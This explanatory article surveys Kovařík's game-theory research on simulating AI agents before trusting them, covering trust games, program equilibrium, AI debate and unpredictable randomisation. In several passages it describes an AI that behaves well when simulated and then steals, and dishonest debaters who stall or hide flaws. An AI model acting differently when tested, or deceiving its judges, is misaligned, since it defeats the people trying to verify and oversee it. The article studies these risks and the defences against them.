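# Vojtěch Kovařík's research at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab on simulating other agents

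## What question does this research ask, and where did it come from?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Its standard players are people, or firms and states whose decisions people make, and nobody can run a copy of a person to find out in advance what that person will do. But an AI agent is software, so anyone who has its code can run it in a closed test environment and watch how it acts in a given situation. Vojtěch Kovařík, a mathematician who moved into AI safety, has studied how this changes strategic interaction, mainly with Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld at Carnegie Mellon University's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). In this work, "simulation" means running or analysing an agent before the real interaction to learn what it will do.

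The hope is that prediction can partly replace trust. Someone reluctant to give her savings to an AI manager might agree if she could first simulate it to see what it will do with them. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether simulation still helps when both sides behave strategically, whether it helps in every game or backfires in some, and whether the outcome can be computed. The answers are not obvious, because simulation costs money and the AI's owner knows that the other side may prefer not to pay for it.

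### The people and the lab

Kovařík's first papers were in topology. His entry in MaRDI's database of mathematical research lists work from 2017 to 2019 on F-Borel spaces, a topic that concerns how many steps it takes to build a space out of closed sets. It also lists a 2020 article on Monte Carlo tree search, a method that picks moves by sampling many possible continuations of a game, and a 2022 article on multi-agent decision making. On the forum where he posts as VojtaKovarik, he gives his background as mathematics and games of imperfect information (games like poker, in which players do not see everything that matters). He writes there that he now works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In 2019 he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Artificial Intelligence Center of the Czech Technical University. By 2023 he was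 affiliated with FOCAL, and in the summer of 2026 he was posting on the forum mostly about how to test AI systems.

Carnegie Mellon University announced in February 2022 that Conitzer, a computer scientist who also works part-time at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, would lead the new lab. It was founded with $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. The lab's stated goal is to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on cooperation. Conitzer argues for this goal in the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Vincent Conitzer*, saying that designers usually take human beings as their model and so overlook how AI agents could be fundamentally different. Oesterheld earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and was the lab's assistant director before moving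 to Redwood Research, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*.

### The game theory it starts from

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, Alice and Bob, each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are these, with Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting; if Bob defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is her best response in both cases. It is also her best response if Bob plays a mixed strategy, meaning that he picks his action at random with fixed probabilities. If he cooperates with probability p, Alice expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p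 from defecting, which is 1 + p more.

The same calculation applies to Bob, so the game has a single Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), in which both defect and get 1. If both cooperated, each would get 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore a strict Pareto improvement, meaning that it is strictly better for both players, but they cannot reach it by each choosing what is best for themselves.

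Such traps can remain even when every AI system has good goals. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), which sets out the research agenda behind the lab's work, gives an example. Two agents each choose a quality level from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the overall quality is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, after which the other does best to drop to 5, and this continues down to 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each a payoff of 2, even though neither agent's payoff ever differs by more than 4 from the quality that people care about.

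Players can escape some traps if one of them can commit to a strategy in advance. In the trust game, which the agenda also discusses, Alice can give Bob $10. The money triples to $30, and Bob returns as much of it as he likes. A selfish Bob would return nothing, so Alice, foreseeing this, keeps her money. But if Bob can first visibly commit to returning $15, Alice's best response is to give him the $10, which leaves her $5 better off and him $15 better off. The commitment equilibrium, or Stackelberg equilibrium, is the outcome when one player visibly commits to the strategy that serves him best and the other best-responds. A purely selfish Bob dealing in whole dollars would commit to returning $11, the smallest amount that leaves Alice better off.

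Commitment doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because if Bob commits to cooperating, Alice's best response is to defect and take the payoff of 5. A player whose action the other side can look up in advance is in nearly the same position as one who has committed. So simply simulating the other player and then playing a best response can help in the trust game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

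Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine Bob in the trust game as an AI agent that has just received the $30 and has to consider whether it is inside a simulation that Alice is running to test it. They leave open how to model such interactions, what the equilibria look like and how to compute them. Kovařík studies these questions in his papers. Computing equilibria is a serious obstacle because finding the best Nash equilibrium of even a two-player game is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it in reasonable time for all large games.

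### Programs that read each other

An older way to use the openness of software does work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob each submit a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game. In the simplest cooperative one, which goes back to the 1980s, both players submit a program that cooperates if the opposing program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Both then get 3, and a player who switches to any other program meets defection and gets at most 1. This equilibrium is very fragile, because two programs that implement the same idea in slightly different code will defect on each other.

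A less brittle program would predict its opponent by running it. But if both programs do this, Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs a copy of Alice's, which runs Bob's again, and neither ever outputs anything. Oesterheld's 2019 program, εGroundedFairBot, escapes this loop by cooperating immediately with probability 1%, without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies the opponent's action.

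When two such programs meet, every level of the nested simulation has a 1% chance of being the last. The chain is 100 levels deep on average, and the chance that it goes beyond 1,000 is about 0.004%. The program at the last level cooperates outright, and each level above copies the one below it, up to the real interaction.

Nor does it pay to submit something else. If Bob's program always defects, Alice's program still cooperates 1% of the time, and he gets 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 where he could have had 3. If his program cooperates with probability q, hers cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99q. His expected payoff is then 1.04 + 2.95q − 0.99q², which rises all the way to 3 at q = 1. (Conitzer and Oesterheld pay the lone defector 4 instead of 5, which changes the figures and not the conclusion.)

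This result is strong, but it requires both players to have access to each other's code. Nearly all of this literature also assumes that reading and running that code takes nothing from a player's payoff. Kovařík and colleagues say they depart from both assumptions. In their 2023 model, only one player can simulate the other, and must give up some payoff to do so. Conitzer and Oesterheld object that program equilibrium attributes rationality to the people who choose the programs and offers little guidance on how an agent itself should reason or learn.

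### Debate, surrogate goals and the test of equilibrium

Kovařík's earlier safety writing is about a different proposal, AI debate. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested that when a question is too hard for a person to judge an AI system's answer directly, two systems should argue for competing answers in front of that person, and the winner should get the reward. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models this as a game. Both debaters know the true state of the world. They choose their answers simultaneously and then take turns making arguments, after which the judge runs one check and divides the reward. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The winning answer becomes the output, and the paper judges a debate design by how accurate that output is when both debaters play a Nash equilibrium.

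Most of their results concern a simplified model of debate. The world is an endless list of features, each argument truthfully reveals one of them, and the judge hears up to N arguments from each side. If the right answer depends on N features or fewer, equilibrium play always produces it, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If it depends on N + 1 features, the debate can fail. Suppose N = 3 and the question is whether an odd number of four coins show heads. One debater can reveal three coins while the other talks about something irrelevant, and without the fourth coin the judge is left at 50%. The only optimal answer for both debaters is "one half", which is wrong by a half every time. On other questions, a dishonest debater can benefit from stalling by bringing up a suspicious-looking fact that has a good explanation, which the honest debater must spend a turn supplying.

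Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their model omits many things that could go wrong, such as biased judges, bribery and collusion. The debate proposal was still unfinished in 2025. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out how debate might support an argument that a system is safe. According to the summary by UK AISI, the British government institute where they work, success also depends on other components, including a solution to "obfuscated arguments", whose flaws the opposing debater cannot locate.

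Debate depends heavily on its zero-sum rule, as Kovařík argued in a forum post, "AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate", which the index page *Debate (AI safety technique)* dates to 3 July 2020. Suppose someone tries to encourage clarity by changing the rules so that both debaters lose if the debate ends inconclusively. A debater then notices a fatal flaw in her opponent's answer. Pointing it out would raise her chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. She would have pointed it out when confusion meant a draw, but she now leaves the flaw unchallenged because confusion would mean a loss.

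Kovařík raised a similar objection to surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal deliberately comes to care about something worthless, such as not being shot with a water pistol, hoping that people who want to threaten it will threaten that instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised the idea under the name "safe Pareto improvements". In Kovařík's counterexample, bandits switch from guns to water pistols on the understanding that caravans will surrender as often as before. Once almost all bandits have switched, a caravan that always resists earns about 9 and one that gives in earns about 4, so merchants will start ordering their caravans to resist, and the arrangement will no longer work as intended. Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer were well aware of the assumption at issue, and that he did not find it so unrealistic.

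The simulation papers use the same method as the debate paper: they judge a safety proposal by the equilibrium it induces, which is where everyone ends up after adapting to the new rule. This continuity is an inference from comparing the debate paper with Kovařík's 2023 paper, which neither cites it nor draws the connection. Conitzer and Oesterheld's agenda mentions debate only in a footnote, as a case where safety relies on AI systems competing.

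He has also questioned how much a better equilibrium proves. In a forum comment about safe Pareto improvements, posted as VojtaKovarik, he imagines a theorem showing that a certain form of contract leads to a Pareto-improving Nash equilibrium, and asks how he would know whether it helps. He suggests keeping a list of concrete problems to test the idea against, and makes up some examples: a cleaner who skips the hard-to-reach parts of the flat, a sister who borrows the car and never fills the tank, and an academic salary he would like to raise. The contract would be overkill for the first two and wouldn't help with the third, because the university's contracts can't be changed.

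## Does it help if one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do?

Whether a player would pay to find out the other's action depends on the cost, and on how the other behaves when he expects her to look. Kovařík and colleagues put both into one model. They take any two-player game in which each side has finitely many actions, the base game, and give one player an extra action called "simulate". She pays a cost c, learns which action the other player will take, and plays a best response to it. The enlarged game is the simulation game. If u₁ is the simulator's payoff and the simulated player takes action b, simulating gives her

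max over a of u₁(a, b) − c,

and the simulated player gets whatever her best response to b leaves him. A simulation equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this enlarged game in which she simulates with positive probability.

The model rests on strong assumptions. Prediction is perfect, so simulating reveals the exact action even if the simulated agent picks it at random. Only one player can simulate, and she always best-responds to what she learns, which rules out threats to punish the other player at her own expense. The simulated agent either never learns that it has been simulated or cannot act on that knowledge. Without this last assumption, an AI could behave well in the simulation and steal afterwards.

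### Alice and Bobble

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. Bobble shares some of the AI's source code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

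| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

The last row follows from the other two. If the simulation shows cooperation, Alice trusts and gets 25 − 7. If it shows defection, she walks out and loses only the programmer's fee.

Without that row, Alice always walks out. If Bobble defects with probability d, her expected payoff from trusting is 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d, which is positive only when d is below 20%. But if there is any chance that Alice will trust, Bobble does better by defecting.

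Kovařík and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both players randomise, each with the probabilities that leave the other indifferent. Alice always simulating and Bobble always cooperating is not an equilibrium. If Bobble always cooperates, Alice can save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating, and if she always does that, Bobble will defect.

If Bobble defects with probability d, Alice expects 25 − 125d from trusting blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 = 18 − 25d from simulating. These are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether Alice simulates or trusts. If Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts, Bobble expects 150(1 − s) from defecting. These are equal when 1 − s = 25/150 = 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

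Alice's expected payoff is then 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, and Bobble's is 25. Both would get nothing if she walked out, so Alice is better off by $16,250 and Bobble by $25,000. But Alice still loses all her savings if she trusts blindly and Bobble defects, which happens in 7% × 1/6 of cases, or about 1.2%.

With a general cost c in place of 7, the same calculation gives a defection rate of c/100 and a payoff of 25 − 1.25c for Alice. Her payoff reaches zero at c = 20. Above that, Alice would rather walk out than play her equilibrium strategy, so the equilibrium no longer exists.

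There is also a worse equilibrium, which exists at every positive simulation cost. If Bobble always defects, a simulation can only confirm what Alice already expects, so she walks out without paying for one. And if she is going to walk out anyway, Bobble gains nothing by cooperating. The model does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

### What is a simulation worth?

Both equilibria make more sense in terms of the value of information. This is the difference between what the simulator would expect if she learned the other player's action for free and what she can expect from her best choice without learning it. In Alice's case it depends on how often Bobble defects:

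- If d is 20% or less, she would otherwise trust, so the information is worth 25(1 − d) − (25 − 125d) = 100d.
- If d is above 20%, she would otherwise walk out with nothing, so it is worth 25(1 − d).

The value of a simulation to Alice rises from $0 to a peak of $20,000 at d = 20%, then falls back to $0 when Bobble always defects. She therefore never simulates if the price is above $20,000.

A player who sometimes simulates and sometimes doesn't must be indifferent between the two. She would always simulate if the information were worth more than it cost, and never if it were worth less. So in any equilibrium where she simulates only some of the time, the value of information equals the cost of simulating. Bobble's 7% defection rate makes a $7,000 simulation worth its cost.

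An equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium of the simulation game exactly when the information is worth no more than it costs. If simulation costs 7, Alice can walk out in equilibrium only if Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, because simulating him would then gain her at most 25 × 0.28 = 7. If neither player randomises in a base-game equilibrium, simulation reveals nothing new, so the equilibrium remains whenever simulation isn't subsidised. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody pays to simulate, because the information could never change the best response.

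Alice simulates just as often when simulation gets cheaper. Her probability of simulating has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on the cost. Bobble's probability of defecting has to keep Alice indifferent, so it changes with the cost she pays. If the price falls from $19,000 to $1,000, Alice still simulates 5/6 of the time, while Bobble's defection rate falls from 19% to 1%. Alice's payoff rises from 1.25 to 23.75 and Bobble's stays at 25.

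Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in every finite game, except at a finite number of costs that they call breakpoints. As the cost varies between two neighbouring breakpoints, each equilibrium can be continued by keeping the simulator's strategy fixed and changing the simulated player's strategy linearly. In Alice's game the breakpoints are 0 and 20, but in a game where two friends try to meet at one of n cafés, the number of breakpoints can grow exponentially with n.

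### Which games does simulation improve?

The main positive result covers generalised trust games, in which letting the simulated player commit to a single action would make both players strictly better off than in any Nash equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation is cheap enough, every such game has a simulation equilibrium that is a strict Pareto improvement over all equilibria of the base game. The proof assumes that when the simulator has several equally good responses to an action, the simulated player doesn't care which she picks.

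The proof builds an equilibrium like Alice and Bobble's. The simulated player mostly takes the action he would have committed to and occasionally deviates. The simulator randomizes between simulating him and responding as if he had not deviated. The simulated player must have a tempting deviation, because otherwise the cooperative outcome would already be an equilibrium of the base game and could not improve on every such equilibrium. He deviates with probability proportional to the cost of simulating, so as that cost goes to zero, both players' payoffs approach what they would get under commitment.

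This result shows only that the good equilibrium is possible, since the bad one may survive alongside it. A subsidy would remove the bad equilibrium, because if Alice were paid to simulate, she would do so every time, and Bobble's best choice would be to cooperate. But Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, doubt that a company in Bobble's position could achieve this, because Alice would be tempted to do a careless analysis and keep part of the money.

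A low simulation cost also makes many games easier to solve. If the cost is between zero and the first breakpoint above it, each player in any equilibrium uses either one action or a mixture of two. All the equilibria can then be found in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table. This result applies to games with generic payoffs, meaning it holds with probability 1 if every payoff is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

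The proof works by comparing the simulated player's possible deviations. For each one that benefits him only if he isn't simulated, the relevant ratio is his gain if he isn't simulated divided by his loss if he is. Bobble gains 125 by defecting unobserved and loses 25 if Alice simulates, so the ratio is 5 and she must simulate with probability 5/(5 + 1) to deter him. In general, the simulator has to deter the deviation with the highest ratio. In a generic game no two ratios are equal, so only one deviation remains to consider. A similar argument covers deviations that benefit him only if he is simulated. That leaves a short list of candidate equilibria to check.

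Assuming generic payoffs excludes many games in which one player can end the interaction early, because the other's choice then makes no difference and the payoff table contains ties. In Alice's game, for example, walking out gives 0, 0 in both columns.

With such ties, simulation games can be as hard to solve as games in general. Kovařík and colleagues show this by placing an arbitrary game inside a trust game, so that the players reach it only when Alice trusts blindly and Bob defects. They choose the other payoffs so that Alice would rather walk out than play the inner game, while Bob would rather play it than cooperate. In every simulation equilibrium, the two then play an equilibrium of the inner game whenever they reach it. A fast method for finding simulation equilibria would therefore also solve the inner game, whatever it is.

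It is also hard to tell whether simulation helps. Given a game and a cost of simulation, deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every existing one is co-NP-hard, which is as serious an obstacle as NP-hardness. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives the first player more than some amount x, which is known to be hard. It builds a larger game in which simulation always leads to an outcome worth exactly x to her and is very good for the other player. This outcome is at least as good for both players as every old equilibrium only if none of them gave her more than x.

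To make sure she simulates even when simulation is expensive, the construction adds a round of rock-paper-scissors with stakes of c + 1 for her. Seeing the other player's move lets her win every time, which more than covers the cost.

Kovařík and colleagues conclude that for generic games one can quickly determine whether simulation is likely to help. This seems too strong. Their fast method finds the equilibria of the game with cheap simulation, but the comparison also requires the equilibria of the game without simulation, which may still be hard to find.

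### When simulation backfires

In zero-sum games, simulation can only help the simulator at the other player's expense. Suppose Alice and Bob each pick a number from 1 to 10, and Bob pays Alice 1 if they match, while she pays him 1 if they don't. Without simulation, she wins a tenth of the time and loses 0.8 per game on average. If she can simulate Bob for free, she wins every time, so Bob has no reason to make his code available.

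More surprisingly, the option to simulate can hurt the simulator herself. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, which they call the commitment game:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so without simulation Alice plays down, and she gets 2 while Bob gets 1. But if Bob expects Alice to simulate him, he prefers to play right, because her best response is then up, which gives him 2 and her 1. If simulating has a small cost c, there is an equilibrium in which Alice simulates half the time and plays up otherwise, while Bob plays left with probability c/2. If c is 0.1, Alice gets 0.95 and Bob gets 2.

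The option to simulate can hurt Alice, even though nobody forces her to use it, because she cannot credibly promise not to. The original equilibrium survives alongside one that is worse for her unless simulation is subsidised, in which case only the worse one remains.

In another example, simulation leaves both players worse off. Alice proposes a joint start-up to Bob. If he accepts, each earns 100, and Bob puts his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Alice can then try to guess the password. A correct guess gives her 200 and Bob −10, while a wrong one sends her to jail, with a payoff of −999. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she doesn't try, and the project goes ahead. With simulation, she can learn the password and gain an extra 100, so simulating is worthwhile if it costs less than 100. Bob foresees this and turns her down because he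 can't keep the password secret.

Sometimes an intermediate cost of simulation is best. Suppose that Bob, once Alice has agreed to deal with him, can choose between the joint project and a guessing game in which she will almost certainly lose 150 unless she simulates him. If simulation is too expensive to use, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice walks out. If it is free, Alice would beat him in the guessing game and steal from him in the joint project, so Bob walks out. At a cost of 101, simulating is worthwhile as protection against the guessing game but not quite worthwhile for theft alone. Kovařík and colleagues find an equilibrium at this cost in which Alice simulates a quarter of the time and Bob chooses the guessing game less than 1% of the time. Alice's payoff is about 100 and Bob's is about 75, because she still steals from him when she simulates and finds that he has chosen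 the joint project.

### An older question in economics

The economist Felix Várdy had analysed the same setting, without reference to AI, in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (2004). A leader moves first, and a follower can pay a small cost to see what the leader did. If neither player randomises, the leader gains nothing from moving first, however small the cost. In equilibrium the follower already knows what the leader will do, so she doesn't pay to look, and the leader's choice therefore cannot influence hers. Allowing the players to randomise restores the advantage when the cost is low, according to the summary in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005).

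Várdy asked what commitment is worth to the leader, whereas Kovařík asks whether both players gain, and the answers can differ. In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) give an example in which two firms choose how much to produce. If they choose simultaneously, each earns 6. If one commits first and the other sees its choice, the leader earns 7 and the follower 2. Restoring the value of commitment here would hurt the follower, much as simulation hurts Alice in the commitment game.

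The economic work also shows that the value of simulation depends heavily on whether the simulated player is willing to randomise. Morgan and Várdy study contests, such as two pressure groups spending money to influence a law, in which each side can choose any level of effort. However likely the follower is to look, the leader has a single best level of effort, so he never randomises. The follower therefore never pays to look, and the value of commitment disappears at any positive cost. Morgan and Várdy (2013) extend this to standard models of firms competing on quantity or price. These results don't contradict Kovařík's theorems, which assume finitely many actions. But the theorems would not cover a company that could skim any amount from Alice's account, instead of taking everything or nothing.

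Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer doubt that this fragility matters much in practice, because it requires the follower to be completely certain of what the leader will do. If the follower is even slightly unsure of the leader's preferences or rationality, looking has some value, and commitment can work again. This seems a reasonable point about AI systems too, since a customer who isn't sure whether a company is honest has a reason to inspect its software even if the company isn't randomising.

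### Is it the same agent?

The practical limits are more serious. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, Alice has to know that the agent she simulates is the one she will deal with. Bobble could give her fake source code, or share the real code and change it afterwards. It might also refuse to share code that contains trade secrets. The simulation has to cover every part of the agent that affects its behaviour. The agent must also be unable to tell the simulation from the real interaction, which may get harder to ensure as AI systems become more capable.

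Even with the right code, Alice may not be able to predict the other player's exact action. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues call perfect prediction an idealisation that may often be unrealistic, partly because an AI may have access to randomness that the simulator cannot predict.

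## What if the simulated agent can randomise in ways nobody can predict?

If an AI agent draws its random numbers from a physical device, nobody can predict exactly what it will do, even with a perfect copy of its code. Running the copy can show at most how likely each action is. Kovařík worked out the consequences with Nathaniel Sauerberg of the University of Texas, Lewis Hammond of Oxford and Conitzer in the 2024 paper, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in May 2025. The main positive result of 2023 was that cheap simulation helps in every generalised trust game. They show that this no longer holds, and that in the simplest such game cheap simulation doesn't help at all.

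### Whose randomness is it?

Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against a software agent that Bob has chosen. The agent picks each move with probability 1/3, using its own random number generator. With pure-strategy simulation, the kind studied in 2023, Alice learns which move the agent will make and wins every time. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only the three probabilities, which give her no advantage.

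Bob could produce the same odds by choosing at random between three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Alice would then learn the move from either kind of simulation, because Bob makes his random choice before she simulates.

A strategy for Bob is therefore a probability distribution over robots, each of which may also randomise. If he sends a robot that always plays rock 70% of the time and one that chooses evenly between rock, paper and scissors 30% of the time, he plays rock in 80% of games. Simulating the robot guarantees Alice a win in 70% of games and doesn't help her in the rest. Her results would be different against a single robot that plays rock with probability 80%.

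If σ is the robot's mixed strategy and u₁ is Alice's payoff, pure-strategy simulation gives her

average over b drawn from σ of [max over a of u₁(a, b)] − c,

while mixed-strategy simulation gives her

max over a of u₁(a, σ) − c.

She never gets more in the second case than in the first, because in the first she can choose a separate response to each action, while in the second she has to choose one response to the whole mixture. Kovařík and colleagues assume that when several responses are equally good for her, she picks the one Bob likes best. They concede that she might do the opposite to press him for better terms, but Bob could usually counter this by changing his probabilities very slightly.

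### Why the trust game breaks down

The trust game in this paper has different payoffs from the Bobble example. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, with which it can make a profit of $40,000. In thousands of dollars, each player gets 20 if Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Both get 0 if she walks out, and simulating costs her 2.

With pure-strategy simulation, the 2023 paper's method gives an equilibrium in which Bob defects 2% of the time and Alice simulates him 80% of the time. Her expected payoff is 17.6 and his is 20.

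Now suppose that she can learn only the robot's probability of cooperating, q. If she trusts it, she expects

20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100,

and Bob expects 100 − 80q. He therefore wants q to be as low as possible, provided she still trusts the robot.

Bob can safely send a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still expect 18.8 from trusting it. At 85%, she would expect 2, which exactly covers the cost of simulating. Bob can go lower still, because Alice has already paid that cost by the time she learns the cooperation rate, and she can't get it back by walking out. She will trust any robot that gives her an expected payoff of at least 0 from that point, so Bob can go down to 100/120, or 83.3%. This earns him 33.3 when she trusts, compared with 20 from a robot that always cooperates.

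Bob gains from this shading whether Alice simulates or trusts blindly, so he never sends a robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time if there is any chance that she will trust it. Simulating such a robot costs her 2 and leads to an interaction worth nothing to her. She therefore never simulates in equilibrium, and the players are back in the original game, where she walks out. Making simulation cheaper doesn't help, since the argument works at any positive cost. Bob loses too, because he gets 0, whereas a predictable robot would earn him 20.

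### Partial trust

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice has a good alternative to trusting the robot completely. In the paper's example, she can secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes and more secure banks. This lowers the profit, but also limits how much the robot can steal:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
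| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Partial trust gives her 10q − 25(1 − q) = 35q − 25. Full trust is at least as good when 120q − 100 ≥ 35q − 25, which means q is at least 75/85 (about 88.2%). She prefers partial trust when q is between 25/35 (about 71.4%) and 75/85, and walks out when q is below 25/35.

If Bob knew that Alice would simulate, he would now stop shading at 88.2%. At that rate she still trusts fully, so he earns 29.4 and she expects 5.9. If he shaded further, she would switch to partial trust and he would earn at most 14.3.

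As in the Bobble example, he cannot send this robot every time, because Alice would then stop simulating. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, he mostly sends the 88.2% robot and sometimes the always-defect robot, while Alice either simulates the robot or partially trusts it without simulating it.

The probabilities follow from the usual indifference conditions. For Alice, simulating and blind partial trust are equally good against the 88.2% robot, apart from the cost. Against the always-defect robot, simulating saves her 25. Bob must therefore send that robot with probability 2/25, or 8%. If Alice simulates with probability s, the always-defect robot earns Bob 25(1 − s). The 88.2% robot earns him 500/17 when she simulates and trusts it fully, and 200/17 when she trusts it partially. The condition is

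25(1 − s) = (500/17)s + (200/17)(1 − s),

which gives s = 9/29, or about 31%. Alice then expects 58/17, about 3.4, and Bob 500/29, about 17.2.

Alice and the robot are both better off than with nothing, but worse off than if Alice could foresee the robot's exact action. With that kind of pure-strategy simulation, the equilibrium with payoffs of 17.6 and 20 exists in this game too. The gain is also more sensitive to the cost of simulation. At a cost of c, Alice expects (100 − 21c)/17, which falls to zero when c is about 4.8.

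The general theorem covers games in which Alice chooses among several levels of trust. More trust brings larger gains for both if Bob cooperates and a larger loss for her if he defects. If simulating Bob reduces Alice's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium like the one above, in which she uses the second-highest useful level of trust when she doesn't simulate. Under two conditions, this equilibrium is a strict Pareto improvement over walking out.

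The first condition is that some lower level of trust offers a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. In the example, partial trust offers a gain of 10 for a risk of 25, while full trust offers a gain of 20 for a risk of 100. If partial trust put 50 at risk, Alice could do equally well by tossing a coin between full trust and walking out, and Bob could again lower his robot's chance of cooperating to 83.3%. The other condition is that full trust is valuable enough to Bob. Otherwise he might prefer an in-between robot that earns only partial trust. Here the best such robot would earn him 14.3, less than the 17.2 he gets with full trust.

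### If the robot can see how far Alice trusts it

Simulation helps Alice in this example only if the robot cannot see which option she has taken. If it could, Bob could program it to always defect under partial trust and to cooperate 83.3% of the time under full trust. Alice would then expect −25 under partial trust and 0 under full trust, so simulation would again be worthless to her.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the simulated player observes the simulator's move before acting, mixed-strategy simulation cannot add an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players. Because the robot can respond differently to each of Alice's options, Bob can make all but one of them as bad for her as possible. He can then adjust the robot's response to the remaining option until she gets no more than she could have guaranteed herself, so she won't pay to simulate. This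 result covers the simple trust game, where it makes no difference whether the robot moves after seeing that Alice has trusted it.

The paper's abstract states this result without qualification, but the theorem assumes that the robot never chooses a response when another would be better for both players. This rules out, for example, a robot that destroys money to punish Alice. Even so, the result looks like a serious limit on the partial-trust solution, because an AI system that manages an account can normally see how much money is in it, and so how far its owner trusts it.

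### Trust combined with coordination

Simulation can also be worthwhile when Alice learns something from it other than whether Bob is honest. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose one of two joint projects or stay out. A player who stays out gets 1. If they choose different projects, both get 0. If they choose the same one, they play a trust game in which cooperation gives each of them 20, while defection gives Alice −99 and Bob 40. Alice can also walk out at this stage, which gives her 10 in one project and 9 in the other, and gives Bob −99.

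Without simulation, both stay out, because Bob would defect in either project and Alice would therefore walk out of it. With simulation, Bob cooperates just often enough to make Alice indifferent between trusting him and walking out, as before. But walking out is now worth 10 or 9 to her, depending on the project, which is much better than staying out from the start. Bob's expected payoff is about 21.7 in the project she prefers and 21.8 in the other.

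In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually chooses Alice's preferred project and occasionally his own. Alice either goes to her preferred project without simulating him or simulates him to learn which one he chose. If simulation costs 0.9, Bob chooses his own project 10% of the time. Simulating him then gains Alice an average of 9 × 10% = 0.9, which equals the cost. She simulates with probability 129/130, and the expected payoffs are 9 for Alice and about 21.7 for Bob. Bob doesn't try to cheat her because she would almost certainly find out and leave, giving him −99.

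Kovařík and colleagues prove that this works whenever the players prefer different projects, being caught is bad enough for Bob, and simulating lowers Alice's payoff only slightly. But they warn that the equilibrium is unstable. If Bob chooses his own project slightly too often, Alice does best to simulate every time. Bob then does best to choose his own project every time, which leaves Alice no reason to simulate, and in the end both stay out. They say the partial-trust equilibrium doesn't have this weakness.

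Simulation helps less when the players only need to coordinate and nobody is tempted to cheat. It adds equilibria that are better for both players than choosing at random, but none that is better for both than agreeing on the best option.

### When knowing less is better

In the 2023 start-up example, Alice's ability to simulate Bob ruined a joint venture because she could use it to learn his password. With mixed-strategy simulation, she would learn only that he had picked it at random, so his money would be safe.

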